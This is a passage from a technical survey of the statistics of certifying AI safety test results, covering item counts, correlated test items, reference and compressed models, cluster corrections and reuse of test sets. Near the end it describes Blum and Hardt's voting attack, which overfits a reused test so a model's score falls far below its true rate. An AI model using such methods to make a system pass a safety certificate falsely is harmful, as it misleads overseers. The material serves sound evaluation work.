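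If all constants equal 1 and v = 100, bringing the error down to 1% takes about 65,000 items with localisation and 1,000,000 without. The true constants are larger or unknown, so neither figure can support a certificate. The comparison still shows that for flexible classes and low thresholds, localisation can change the number of items needed more than any adjustment to δ.

For some infinite classes of guardrails, the probability of wrongly certifying one can be calculated exactly. For example, a guardrail might give each attack a suspicion score and block it if the score reaches a cut-off, which can be any number. Raising the cut-off lets through all the attacks that got through before, plus some others. Suppose the evaluator chooses the highest cut-off that lets through at most k of n attacks. The guardrail's true pass rate at that cut-off is τ or more only if at most k of the n attacks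 come from the least suspicious share τ of the attack distribution. This has the same binomial probability as a single guardrail with a true pass rate of exactly τ letting through at most k of n attacks.

Choosing among infinitely many cut-offs therefore requires no extra items. The earlier 82-item test, which allows 10 passes against a 20% threshold, remains valid for whichever cut-off the evaluator picks. A union bound over 1,000 cut-offs would reduce the limit to 3 passes.

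Localisation does not help with the class of all possible fine-tunes. A fine-tune may memorise the answers to a few hundred items and fail nearly everything else. Its true pass rate is then close to zero, so it stays in the class even when r is tiny. If for every pattern of coin flips there is such a model that matches it, the local Rademacher average is still about 1/2, and the upper bound on the pass rate exceeds 100%. This agrees with the limit Müller and colleagues proved for very flexible classes.

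Local Rademacher averages are hard to compute for prompts. Bartlett and colleagues show how to estimate one from data, but their method repeatedly searches for the member of the class that best fits randomly altered scores. Yu and colleagues proved that this kind of search over prompts is NP-hard.

### Members that pass the same items

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses the similarity between models to explain why image-recognition benchmarks stayed informative after years of reuse. It groups similar models using a similarity cover, which is a smaller set of models, real or hypothetical, such that every model in the class agrees with two of them on at least a share η of items. One of the two must have a pass rate no higher than that model's, and the other a pass rate no lower. Two models agree on an item if they get the same score on it,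 even if they give different wrong answers.

Let M be the size of the smallest such cover. The one-sided form of their Theorem 2 bounds the probability that any of the N members scores at least γ below its true pass rate:

$$M e^{-n\gamma^2/2} + N \exp\left[-\frac{n\gamma}{4}\ln\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{4(1-\eta)}\right)\right]$$

If a member scores γ too low, then either its representative in the cover scores at least γ/2 too low, or the two models' errors differ by at least γ/2. The first term accounts for the first case and needs a union bound only over the cover. The second term still includes all N members, but it shrinks rapidly when members almost always agree with their representatives.

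The formula is too loose for most tests. With a million members, a margin of 5 percentage points, δ = 0.05 and one model that covers all the members with 85% agreement, the theorem requires about 16,800 items, while Hoeffding's inequality with a plain union bound requires 3,363.

Mania and colleagues acknowledge that standard formulas are too loose at realistic sizes, so they calculate the probabilities numerically. They studied 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. On average, two classifiers had the same score on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. With a plain union bound, an evaluator could test 257,397 models and be 95% sure that every observed accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the true one. Accounting for the similarity between models roughly quadrupled that number.

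That gain saves only a modest number of items, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of models. Testing four times as many models without using their similarity would take about 5,000 more images, a tenth of the set. Mania and colleagues get a much larger figure, about 100 million models, by assuming that every model gets the easy images right and that the models' mistakes on the rest are independent. They concede that the mistakes aren't exactly independent, but argue that this makes their figure conservative.

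The gains are larger when models are more closely related. An automated search over network designs for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, produced models that agreed on about 97.5% of images. This similarity raised the number of models that could be tested by a factor of 10 to 12. Comparing checkpoints from one training run is probably closer to this case than to the ImageNet one.

### Comparing a model with a reference

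A developer often has a well-tested model and wants to certify a variant of it. Let A and B be the scores of the variant and the reference on the same item. Their difference is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) \le \Pr(A \ne B) = d$$

where d is the disagreement rate. Testing the difference instead of the variant's own score replaces the variance τ(1 − τ) with a number no larger than d.

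Suppose the reference is known to pass 28% of items, the threshold is 30%, and the variant disagrees with the reference on at most 5% of items. If the variant also scores 28%, the Chernoff bound requires 3,105 items to certify it directly at δ = 0.05. If the observed difference between the two models is zero, the same kind of bound on the difference requires 717 items. With a disagreement rate below 2%, the variant would need no further test, because two pass rates cannot differ by more than the disagreement rate.

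For multiple-choice items, the evaluator can bound the disagreement rate without an answer key, since two models that choose the same answer must get the same score.

High agreement does not by itself make a model a good reference. Two unrelated models that each pass 5% of items agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

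$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of items on which two models have the same score, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. If both models have pass rate p, they disagree on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − κ) of items. The difference between their scores therefore has a smaller variance than the variant's own score only if κ is above 1/2. The average figures for the ImageNet classifiers give a κ of about 0.6, so using one of them as a reference for another would reduce the number of items needed by roughly a fifth.

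Ordinary pairs of language models are close to the break-even point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that, on most tests, the difference between two models' scores has about the same variance as one model's score. For models with equal pass rates, that corresponds to a κ of about 1/2. An arbitrarily chosen model is therefore a poor reference, even if its score is known exactly.

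Other measurements suggest which references might do better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. The rate was higher for models from the same developer and for pairs of accurate models. This evidence is indirect, because two wrong answers get the same score whether or not they match. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

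Even so, the similarity between different developers' models is limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models repeatedly on 46 hard science questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer matched that of each Claude model on only 48–63% of the questions.

Some disagreement is due only to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang found that this randomness usually contributes more to the variance of a score difference than the choice of questions does. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 coding tasks, the standard error from random answers was about six times that from the choice of tasks. Averaging 36 answers per task would give the same precision with about one-eighteenth as many tasks, but would roughly double the total number of answers. This is worthwhile when tasks are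 harder to obtain than computing time, as with realistic hacking challenges.

### Compressed models

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. The original is then a natural reference. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many items it takes to show that compression changed a score by less than a margin m:

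$$n \ge \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

The two constants are the normal quantiles for a 5% error level and 80% power. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero. Singh estimated d from public records of 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters.

For a margin of 2 percentage points, an evaluator needs 2,164 items on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 749 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA is the harder test, but its typical disagreement rate is 4.8%, compared with 14.0% for MMLU. If the evaluator ran the two models on separate sets of items, MMLU would require 7,727 items and GPQA 7,233. These numbers are similar because the models' accuracies on both tests are close enough to 50% to give similar variances.

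A hard question does not necessarily produce disagreement, because a model that is confidently wrong usually stays wrong after compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured this for the model Clef-flash. The original model was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, and 86% of the answers that changed in one 4-bit version were to these questions. Among 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident, 11 answers changed in that version. The disagreement rate therefore depends largely on how many questions the model is unsure about.

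The gap between MMLU and GPQA probably also reflects which models Singh could find. Most of the comparisons come from an older public leaderboard that did not include GPQA, and the compression methods of that period changed about three times as many scores as newer methods do. An evaluator should measure d on the pair of models being compared instead of taking it from a table.

Singh's counts also give less power than stated for showing equivalence in both directions. If the true difference is zero, a test of 2,164 items has an 80% chance of showing that the compressed model scores less than 2 points above the original, and the same chance of showing that it scores less than 2 points below. The chance of showing both is only about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes about 3,000 items on MMLU and 1,040 on GPQA. A safety certificate needs only the upper limit, so the smaller counts are enough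 for one.

The assumption of zero true difference matters more. If compression raises the pass rate by 1 point, only 1 point of the margin remains, and the number of items required on MMLU rises to 8,656.

Equal scores are weak evidence that two models behave alike. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a 198-question test on which 17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had stated a margin in advance.

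To use this method for safety, a developer could certify that the original model's pass rate is below 18% and that compression adds less than 2 percentage points. Together, these results certify that the compressed model's pass rate is below a 20% threshold. The probability of false certification is at most the sum of the two tests' false certification probabilities. However, Singh's disagreement rates come from tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, and compression may affect refusals of harmful requests differently.

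### Where localisation saves little

Counting only members with low pass rates doesn't help when the threshold is near 50%, because the variance there is close to its maximum. The local Rademacher bound can require many more items than the simpler methods. Suppose one of 1,000 members scores 45% against a threshold of 50%. The first term of the bound multiplies the observed rate by K/(K − 1), so K has to exceed 10 before the total can fall below the threshold, and a large K inflates the other terms. With the sharper constants and the best choice of K, the bound requires about 95,000 items, compared with 1,981 for Hoeffding's inequality combined with a union bound.

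A reference model, by contrast, saves the most items near a threshold of 50%, where the variance it replaces is largest, and the fewest at low thresholds. At a threshold of 1%, the per-item variance is only 0.0099, so the two models would have to disagree on far fewer than 1% of items to make the comparison worthwhile. Comparing dissimilar models can take more items than testing the new model directly, because the difference between two unrelated scores has about twice the variance of one score.

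The savings also depend on knowing the reference's pass rate. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the reference scores 28% and the threshold is 30%, the developer must also test the reference and splits δ equally between the two tests. Showing that the reference is below 28.5% takes about 60,000 items. This leaves the variant a margin of 1.5 points, and testing it takes about 1,600 items, compared with 3,105 for a direct test. Testing even 1,000 variants directly with a union bound would take only about 10,300 shared items, provided all the variants were fixed in advance. A reference is therefore worthwhile mainly when an earlier, much larger test has already measured its pass rate.

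The gradual rise in risk that Ziosi and colleagues warn of can also occur if each new version serves as the reference for the next. Five updates that each raise the pass rate by less than 2 points can together raise it by almost 10. Comparing every version with the original avoids this, but the disagreement rate tends to grow as versions move further from the original, which increases the number of items needed.

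## Items that depend on one another

The requirements so far assume that every item is drawn independently, but test items often share a source. A reading test asks several questions about each passage. Red-teamers put different requests into one template, or paraphrase one request in many ways. One simulated computer network may host a dozen hacking tasks, and evaluators often sample several answers to the same item. Items with a common source form a cluster, and a model tends to pass or fail them together.

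### Where the proofs fail

Hoeffding's and Chernoff's bounds replace the expected value of a product with a product of expected values, which is valid only for independent scores. Suppose two items from one cluster each have pass rate τ, and their scores have correlation ρ. Then, for any λ > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda(X_1+X_2)}\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda X_1}\right]\right)^2 + \rho\,\tau(1-\tau)\left(1-e^{-\lambda}\right)^2$$

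The last term is zero for independent items. When ρ is positive, the true value exceeds the product, so the bounds can understate the chance of a low score.

ρ is positive because the model's pass rate varies between clusters. Some passages are harder to follow than others. Some templates trigger a refusal whatever request they contain, and paraphrases keep most of the original request's difficulty. A broken tool in a simulated network blocks every task there, and repeated answers are all responses to the same item. If P is the pass rate within a cluster, then ρ = Var(P)/[τ(1 − τ)], the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between clusters.

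Treating dependent items as independent can cause a large error. Suppose 300 items consist of 30 requests, each written in ten paraphrases that the model always treats alike. A model with a 1% pass rate then has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of passing none of them, but the zero-pass formula, which assumes independence, gives 4.9%.

### The design effect

Let σ² be the variance of one score. The total score of a cluster of m items has m variance terms, each equal to σ², and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's average:

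$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys that sample whole neighbourhoods. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten items per cluster and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so a certificate that would need 600 independent items needs about 1,140 clustered ones.

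Adding items to existing clusters helps less and less. With G clusters, the effective sample size never exceeds G/ρ, however many items each cluster holds. The table shows how to reach an effective size of 600 when ρ = 0.1.

| Clusters | Items per cluster | Total items |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 600 |
| 114 | 10 | 1,140 |
| 80 | 27 | 2,160 |
| 65 | 108 | 7,020 |
| 60 or fewer | no number is enough | – |

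*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* derives the same limit for a single cluster, which can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent observations.

When clusters vary in size, the required sample is larger than the average cluster size suggests, because large clusters contain disproportionately many pairs of items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) calls the average size a reasonable approximation. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that using the average understates the variance whenever ρ is positive, and uses the size-weighted mean Σm²/Σm instead. If half of the clusters have 2 items and half have 18, the average is 10 but the weighted mean is 16.4. At ρ = 0.1, using the weighted mean raises the design effect from 1.9 to 2.54.

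### How large the correlation is

A correlation of 0.1 is optimistic for some tests. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected records of AI agents attempting the same tasks many times and measured the correlation between outcomes on each task.

| Kind of task | Attempts | Tasks | ρ | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use dialogues | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 257 |
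| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 30 |
| Live websites | 200 | 68 | 0.49 | 91 |
| Simple web tasks, small agents | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 39 |
| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 0.64 | 459 |

The effective sample size of the terminal sessions has already reached its limit of 13/0.43, or about 30, so more attempts at those 13 tasks would add almost no information. These records pool different agents, so the correlation for a single model could be higher or lower.

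If a grader rates harmfulness on a scale and a cut-off turns each rating into a pass or a fail, an evaluator must estimate ρ from the passes and fails, not from the ratings. Noonan scored 11,873 reading questions and found almost no correlation between raw scores within a paragraph (−0.003), but a correlation of 0.064 after applying a cut-off at the 90th percentile. The estimate also depends on where the cut-off is. In another dataset, 1,000 rows had an effective sample size of 217 with a cut-off at the median and 621 with one at the 95th percentile.

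Another mistake is to pool groups with different average pass rates when estimating ρ. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, sampled 20 responses to each prompt, and its 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of 407. In its comparison of prompts in different languages, pooling raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35 because the calculation treated the difference between languages as correlation within prompts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns of the same problem when a language model repeatedly judges correct and incorrect answers. In a safety test with fixed shares of biology and hacking items, ρ should likewise be estimated within each subject.

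A third mistake is to calculate the effective sample size from the correlation between cluster averages instead of the correlation between individual questions, which makes it too small. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, generates about 45 questions from each of 118 rules. It reports a ρ near 0.9 and an effective size of about 130, but its reported spread in accuracy between rules implies a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective size of several hundred. A ρ near 0.9 is what one would expect for averages of 45 questions. The clustering is still strong enough to affect results. A comparison of the top two models gives a p-value of 0.154 if every question counts as independent, and 0.507 if every rule counts once.

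### Effective sizes in exact bounds

Kaur describes using the effective sample size in the Clopper–Pearson formula as a first-order heuristic, because the effective size matches only the variance of the score, while a certificate depends on the probability of an unusually low score. The exact bound is also defined for a whole number of independent items, and the effective size is usually not a whole number.

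The alternative that Kaur recommends is the beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own pass rate. These rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean τ and variance ρτ(1 − τ). The chance that the model passes nothing in a cluster of m items is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}, \qquad a = \frac{\tau(1-\rho)}{\rho}, \quad b = \frac{(1-\tau)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

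For a 1% threshold, ten items per cluster and ρ = 0.1, a model scoring exactly at the threshold has a 93.2% chance of passing no items in a cluster, compared with 90.4% if the items were independent. Certifying a model at δ = 0.05 when it passes no items therefore requires 43 clusters, or 430 items. Multiplying the usual 299 items by the design effect gives about 570, so this heuristic is too cautious here.

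Using the effective sample size in the exact binomial bound can also be too lax. Suppose a test has 30 templates, each with enough items that its average is almost exact. A model passes 28% of items on five sevenths of all possible templates and none on the rest, so its true pass rate is 20% and ρ is 0.1. The effective size is close to 300. With 300 items, the exact bound certifies a model as below a 20% threshold if its observed pass rate is at most 16%. This model scores that low 6.0% of the time, above the permitted 5%.

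The beta-binomial model assumes that cluster pass rates follow a beta distribution, but nobody knows whether they do. In the example with a 1% threshold, suppose instead that the tested model passes 10.9% of items in about 9% of clusters and none in the rest. The mean pass rate and ρ are unchanged, but certification takes 470 items instead of 430.

If every score is zero, the data contain no information about ρ, so the evaluator has to take its value from an earlier test or use a method that doesn't need it.

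### Guarantees that assume nothing about the correlation

The simplest such method treats each cluster's average as one observation. The averages lie between 0 and 1, and they are independent if the clusters are, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with the number of clusters in place of the number of items. At an observed margin of 5 percentage points and δ = 0.05, the evaluator needs 600 clusters, or 6,000 items if each cluster has ten.

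The other nine items in each cluster do not reduce this requirement. An evaluator who picks one item at random from each of the 600 clusters has 600 independent items and the same guarantee, and can use the exact binomial bound, which requires fewer items. Scoring the remaining items does make the observed average less variable, so a safe model is less likely to miss certification by chance.

Some tests don't divide into separate clusters. Suppose a developer writes a list of independent scenarios, then builds the first item from scenarios 1 and 2, the second from scenarios 2 and 3, and so on. Each item shares a scenario with the next, so the whole test forms one chain.

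Svante Janson's inequality of 2004 covers such cases. It uses a dependency graph, in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that may depend on each other. More precisely, any two sets of items with no line between them must be independent. *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) gives the inequality for scores between 0 and 1. For a model at the threshold, it becomes

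$$\Pr(q \le \tau - \hat\gamma) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2n\hat\gamma^2}{\chi^*}\right), \qquad n \ge \chi^*\,\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\hat\gamma^2}$$

*Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (2012) defines the factor χ*, called the fractional chromatic number, as the smallest k for which one can draw a random group of unlinked items such that every item has at least a 1/k chance of being in the group. In a test with separate clusters of ten, one can draw one item from each cluster, so χ* is 10. In the chain, one can draw all the odd-numbered items or all the even-numbered ones, so χ* is 2. Janson's proof rewrites the total score as a combination of sums over such groups. The items within each group are independent, so the product step is valid again.

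At a 5-point margin, the chain needs 1,199 items. Separate clusters of ten need 6,000, the same as with cluster averages.

Janson's inequality requires more items than necessary when clusters differ in size, because its factor depends on the largest cluster. *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (2021) gives the example of nine variables, three that depend on one another and six that are independent. Janson's factor is 3, as if all nine were in groups of three. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to cluster totals gives a factor of (3² + 6)/9, or about 1.67. This is the size-weighted mean from Noonan's design effect, with ρ set to 1.

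The assumption-free methods therefore require enough clusters to cover the worst possible correlation. For clusters of ten items with ρ = 0.1, the design effect calculation requires 114 clusters, while these methods require 600. The choice between them depends mostly on how hard it is to create new clusters. Templates are easy to write, so a developer can write 600 of them and use each once. Building 600 simulated networks may be impossible, in which case the certificate has to rely on an estimate of ρ.

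### Several answers to the same item

Repeated answers are a special kind of cluster, because the evaluator can make the clusters as large as the computing budget allows. Let xᵢ be the probability that the model passes item i, and σᵢ² the variance of a single answer to it. If the evaluator averages K answers to each of n items, the variance of the observed pass rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

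Sampling more answers per item shrinks only the second term of the variance. The first term comes from the choice of items, and only more items can reduce it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example in which the pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and, with one answer per item, the second is 1/6. Two answers per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

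In this example, the ρ in the design effect formula is 1/3. Sampling four answers for each of 300 items gives an effective sample size of 600. A test with 200 items or fewer cannot reach that size, however many answers are sampled per item.

Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, doesn't avoid the problem. In the same example, a temperature of zero would make the model always give its more likely answer, which would remove the randomness within items but triple the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. Changing the temperature also changes the model being tested. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at temperature zero and got nearly identical results. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

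Repeated answers also create two different pass rates that are easy to confuse, as a disclosure about Anthropic's model Claude 2 shows. According to Kaur, the model card reports that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The card also mentions that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640.

The share of prompts with a flagged response is 4/328, or 1.2%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.8%. The card doesn't give enough information to calculate the share of responses that were harmful. If a prompt counted as soon as one of its five responses was flagged, between 4 and 20 responses were flagged, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which is an example of correlation among responses to the same prompt.

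Dividing the 4 prompts by 1,640 responses would mix the two rates and give an upper bound of 0.56%, one-fifth of what the data support.

Kaur considers the rate per response closer to what matters in deployment, since users receive responses. That is right for ordinary users, but for an attacker who can try each prompt five times, the relevant rate is the rate per prompt, which is the share of prompts with at least one flagged response in five. The rate per prompt is also safer to certify. It can't be lower than the rate per response, so an upper bound on it also covers the rate per response, but an upper bound on the rate per response may be too low to cover the rate per prompt.

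In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found none that reported the correlation between responses. With almost no effort, developers could let readers estimate it by publishing the number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the number of harmful responses to each prompt.

### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

Evan Miller of Anthropic brought cluster corrections to the attention of AI evaluators in November 2024, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The paper borrows the clustered standard error from the social sciences:

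$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{clusters}}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{cluster}} (X_i - q)\right)^2$$

The formula adds the deviations from the average q within each cluster before squaring, so the standard error grows when the scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of q. This accounts for the correlation without a separate estimate of ρ.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which poses each of 250 math problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.10, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

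Clustered standard errors rely on the central limit theorem applied to clusters, so they are unreliable when there are few clusters. Anglin tested several remedies by simulating a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average, with ρ around 0.1, on texts by different writers. With 20 writers and about 30 texts from each, 95% intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true rate 93.0% of the time. Multiplying the effective size by (z/t)² raised this to 94.7%, where z is the normal quantile and t is the corresponding quantile of Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. With 20 clusters, the adjustment reduces the effective size by 12%.

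Other tools use the bootstrap. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) resamples whole clusters and warns users that its Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals assume independence. In Anglin's simulation with 20 writers, resampling whole clusters gave intervals that contained the true rate 91.7% of the time, while resampling the writers and then each writer's texts gave 94.7%. Both methods added one artificial writer, with one right and one wrong answer, to stabilise the results.

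In September 2026, Gan and colleagues used the cluster bootstrap to certify cut-offs for an AI judge's score. They wanted to know how many agent attempts the judge could reject as failures without human review, while keeping the share of wrongly rejected successes below 10%. Their procedure tries 40 cut-offs. For each one, it repeatedly draws tasks with replacement, keeps all the attempts at each drawn task, and recalculates the error rate. It certifies a cut-off if the 1 − 0.05/40 quantile of these error rates is at most 10%.

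They compared this with four other procedures on simulated data, using 20, 50, 100 or 500 tasks and correlations of about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, with 300 trials of each combination. The table shows the average share of attempts that each procedure certified for automatic rejection at ρ = 0.5.

| Tasks | Treating attempts as independent | Effective size in exact bound | One attempt per task | Hoeffding on task averages | Task-level bootstrap |
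|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| 50 | 61% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| 100 | 62% | 58% | 6% | 0% | 63% |
| 500 | 64% | 63% | 62% | 56% | 64% |

The bootstrap's true error rate exceeded 10% in at most 1% of trials for every combination, well within the permitted 5%. But treating attempts as independent led to no violations, so the simulation doesn't show that the correction was necessary. Gan and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the slack from dividing δ among 40 cut-offs.

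Real data from the simple web tasks with ρ = 0.80 provide evidence against ignoring clusters. Treating attempts as independent certified 98% of them at an error limit of 20%, but the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of resamples of the 32 tasks. This result indicates how much the error could vary between similar sets of tasks, but it doesn't measure the rate of false certification, because the true error rate on the wider population of tasks is unknown.

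The two methods with finite-sample guarantees, one attempt per task and Hoeffding's inequality on task averages, certified nothing on any of the seven real datasets, partly because of the search over 40 cut-offs. With that search, Hoeffding's inequality needs 335 tasks to certify a rate below 10%, even with no errors, and six of the datasets had 84 or fewer. With one cut-off fixed in advance, it would need 150.

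A more serious problem for safety tests is that the task-level bootstrap gives an upper bound of zero when the observed data contain no passes, because every resample then contains none either. A model with a true pass rate of 5% passes none of 20 independent items 36% of the time, and the bootstrap would certify it in each of those cases. The bootstrap also certified 62% of attempts on a real dataset with only seven tasks, a figure that Gan and colleagues discount. Their guarantee holds only as the number of tasks grows large, and their simulations did not cover thresholds near zero. For a test with few or no passes, an evaluator should use an exact bound with clusters as the units.

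### Sampling from a fixed bank

Dependence can also reduce the number of items needed. Suppose a developer has a fixed bank of N items and draws n of them at random without replacement. Each passed item in the sample leaves one fewer in the rest of the bank, so a run of lucky draws tends to correct itself. Any two scores have correlation −1/(N − 1). Treating the whole sample as a single cluster gives a design effect of

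$$1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}$$

This falls to zero when the sample includes the entire bank, since no uncertainty about the choice of items remains.

Robert Serfling proved a matching version of Hoeffding's inequality in 1974. In the form quoted in *Concentration inequalities on the multislice and for sampling without replacement* (2020), the bound for a model at the threshold is

$$\Pr(q \le \tau - \hat\gamma) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2n\hat\gamma^2}{1-\frac{n-1}{N}}\right)$$

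If n₀ is Hoeffding's requirement for independent items, solving for n gives

$$n \ge n_0\,\frac{N+1}{N+n_0}$$

At a 5-point margin and δ = 0.05, the required sample falls from 600 items to 536 for a bank of 5,000, and to 376 for a bank of 1,000. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) improves the bound slightly when the sample is more than half the bank.

For pass/fail items drawn without replacement, the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution instead of the binomial. If a model passes at least 10 items in a bank of 1,000, a random sample of 258 items has less than a 5% chance of including none of those it passes. A model that passes none of the 258 sampled items can therefore be certified, with 95% confidence, as having a pass rate below 1% on the bank. Independent draws would require 299 items for the same result.

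This assumes that each item has a fixed score, as when the model always answers it the same way. The certificate also covers only the items in the bank. If the developer wrote the bank as a sample of a wider population and wants to certify the pass rate on that population, the 258 items are 258 independent draws from it, and the requirement is again 299 items.

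## Reused test sets and early stopping

The guarantees so far require the evaluator to fix the models and the number of items before seeing any results. For a model chosen beforehand, each test item is a new draw that the model passes with probability p. If the developer has adjusted the model in response to its score on those items, the changes may lower its score on them more than on new items, and the score can fall well below the model's true pass rate. An evaluator who stops testing as soon as the score looks low enough also risks stopping when it is low by chance.

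### Candidates that respond to earlier scores

If a developer lists k candidates before testing them on n items, the union bound limits the gap between observed and true pass rates to the order of √(ln k/n), even for the lowest scorer. When scores influence later candidates, the list is not fixed in advance, so the bound has to cover every candidate the developer might have tested. Each test has n + 1 possible scores, so a developer who follows a fixed rule for choosing the next candidate could reach as many as (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ candidates in round k. Mania and colleagues apply the union bound to all of them, which limits the error to the order of √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

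*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack which shows that the error can grow this fast. The attack combines random guesses at the hidden labels of a machine-learning competition, but it also works on a safety test. Suppose a developer has two models, and exactly one of them passes each item. A router picks one of the two by coin flip for each new request and makes the same choice if that request comes back. Every such router has a true pass rate of 50%. The developer scores k random routers on the same n items, discards those that pass more than half of the items, and builds a final router that follows the majority of the rest on each request.

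The number of items a router passes has a standard deviation of √n/2, so a retained router picks the safe model on about 0.4√n more items than half. That is an advantage of only 0.4/√n per item, but the vote combines about k/2 routers with this advantage. The final router's expected score on the test is

$$\Phi\left(-0.56\sqrt{k/n}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} - 0.23\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function and the approximation holds when k is much smaller than n. With 1,000 routers and 1,000 items, the final router scores about 29%. Its true pass rate is still 50%, because the votes on new requests are coin flips. The lowest scorer among the original 1,000 routers would score about 45%.

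Blum and Hardt ran their version on 4,000 hidden labels. A standard leaderboard showed a strongly biased error rate for the final submission, while the submission's error on 8,000 labels not used for scoring stayed near 50%.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by at least a step size η, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the developer can see at most about 1/η improvements and learns nothing else. This sharply reduces the number of different candidates that the feedback could have led to. With k submissions and n test examples, the largest error in the reported best score is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}, which grows only slowly with k.

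Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and report only one bit per candidate, indicating whether it improved on the best so far. If testing ends after a set number of improvements, the developer's feedback up to the j-th improvement depends only on which candidates improved. With T candidates, there are at most $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possible feedback sequences, since the first candidate always counts as an improvement. A union bound over these sequences gives the required number of items.

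The table shows how many items each kind of feedback requires for an error of at most 5 percentage points at δ = 0.05.

| What the developer learns during testing | 50 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the list is fixed | 1,382 | 1,981 |
| One bit per candidate, with at most 7 improvements | 4,279 | 7,958 |
| The Ladder's best score | about 260,000 | about 350,000 |
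| Every exact score | about 115,000 | about 3 million |

The proofs require these numbers, but those in the last two rows are probably far higher than necessary. Still, exact scores do make a larger test necessary. With 1,000 routers, the voting attack produces a 5-point error on a test of about 20,000 items, ten times as many as a fixed list needs.

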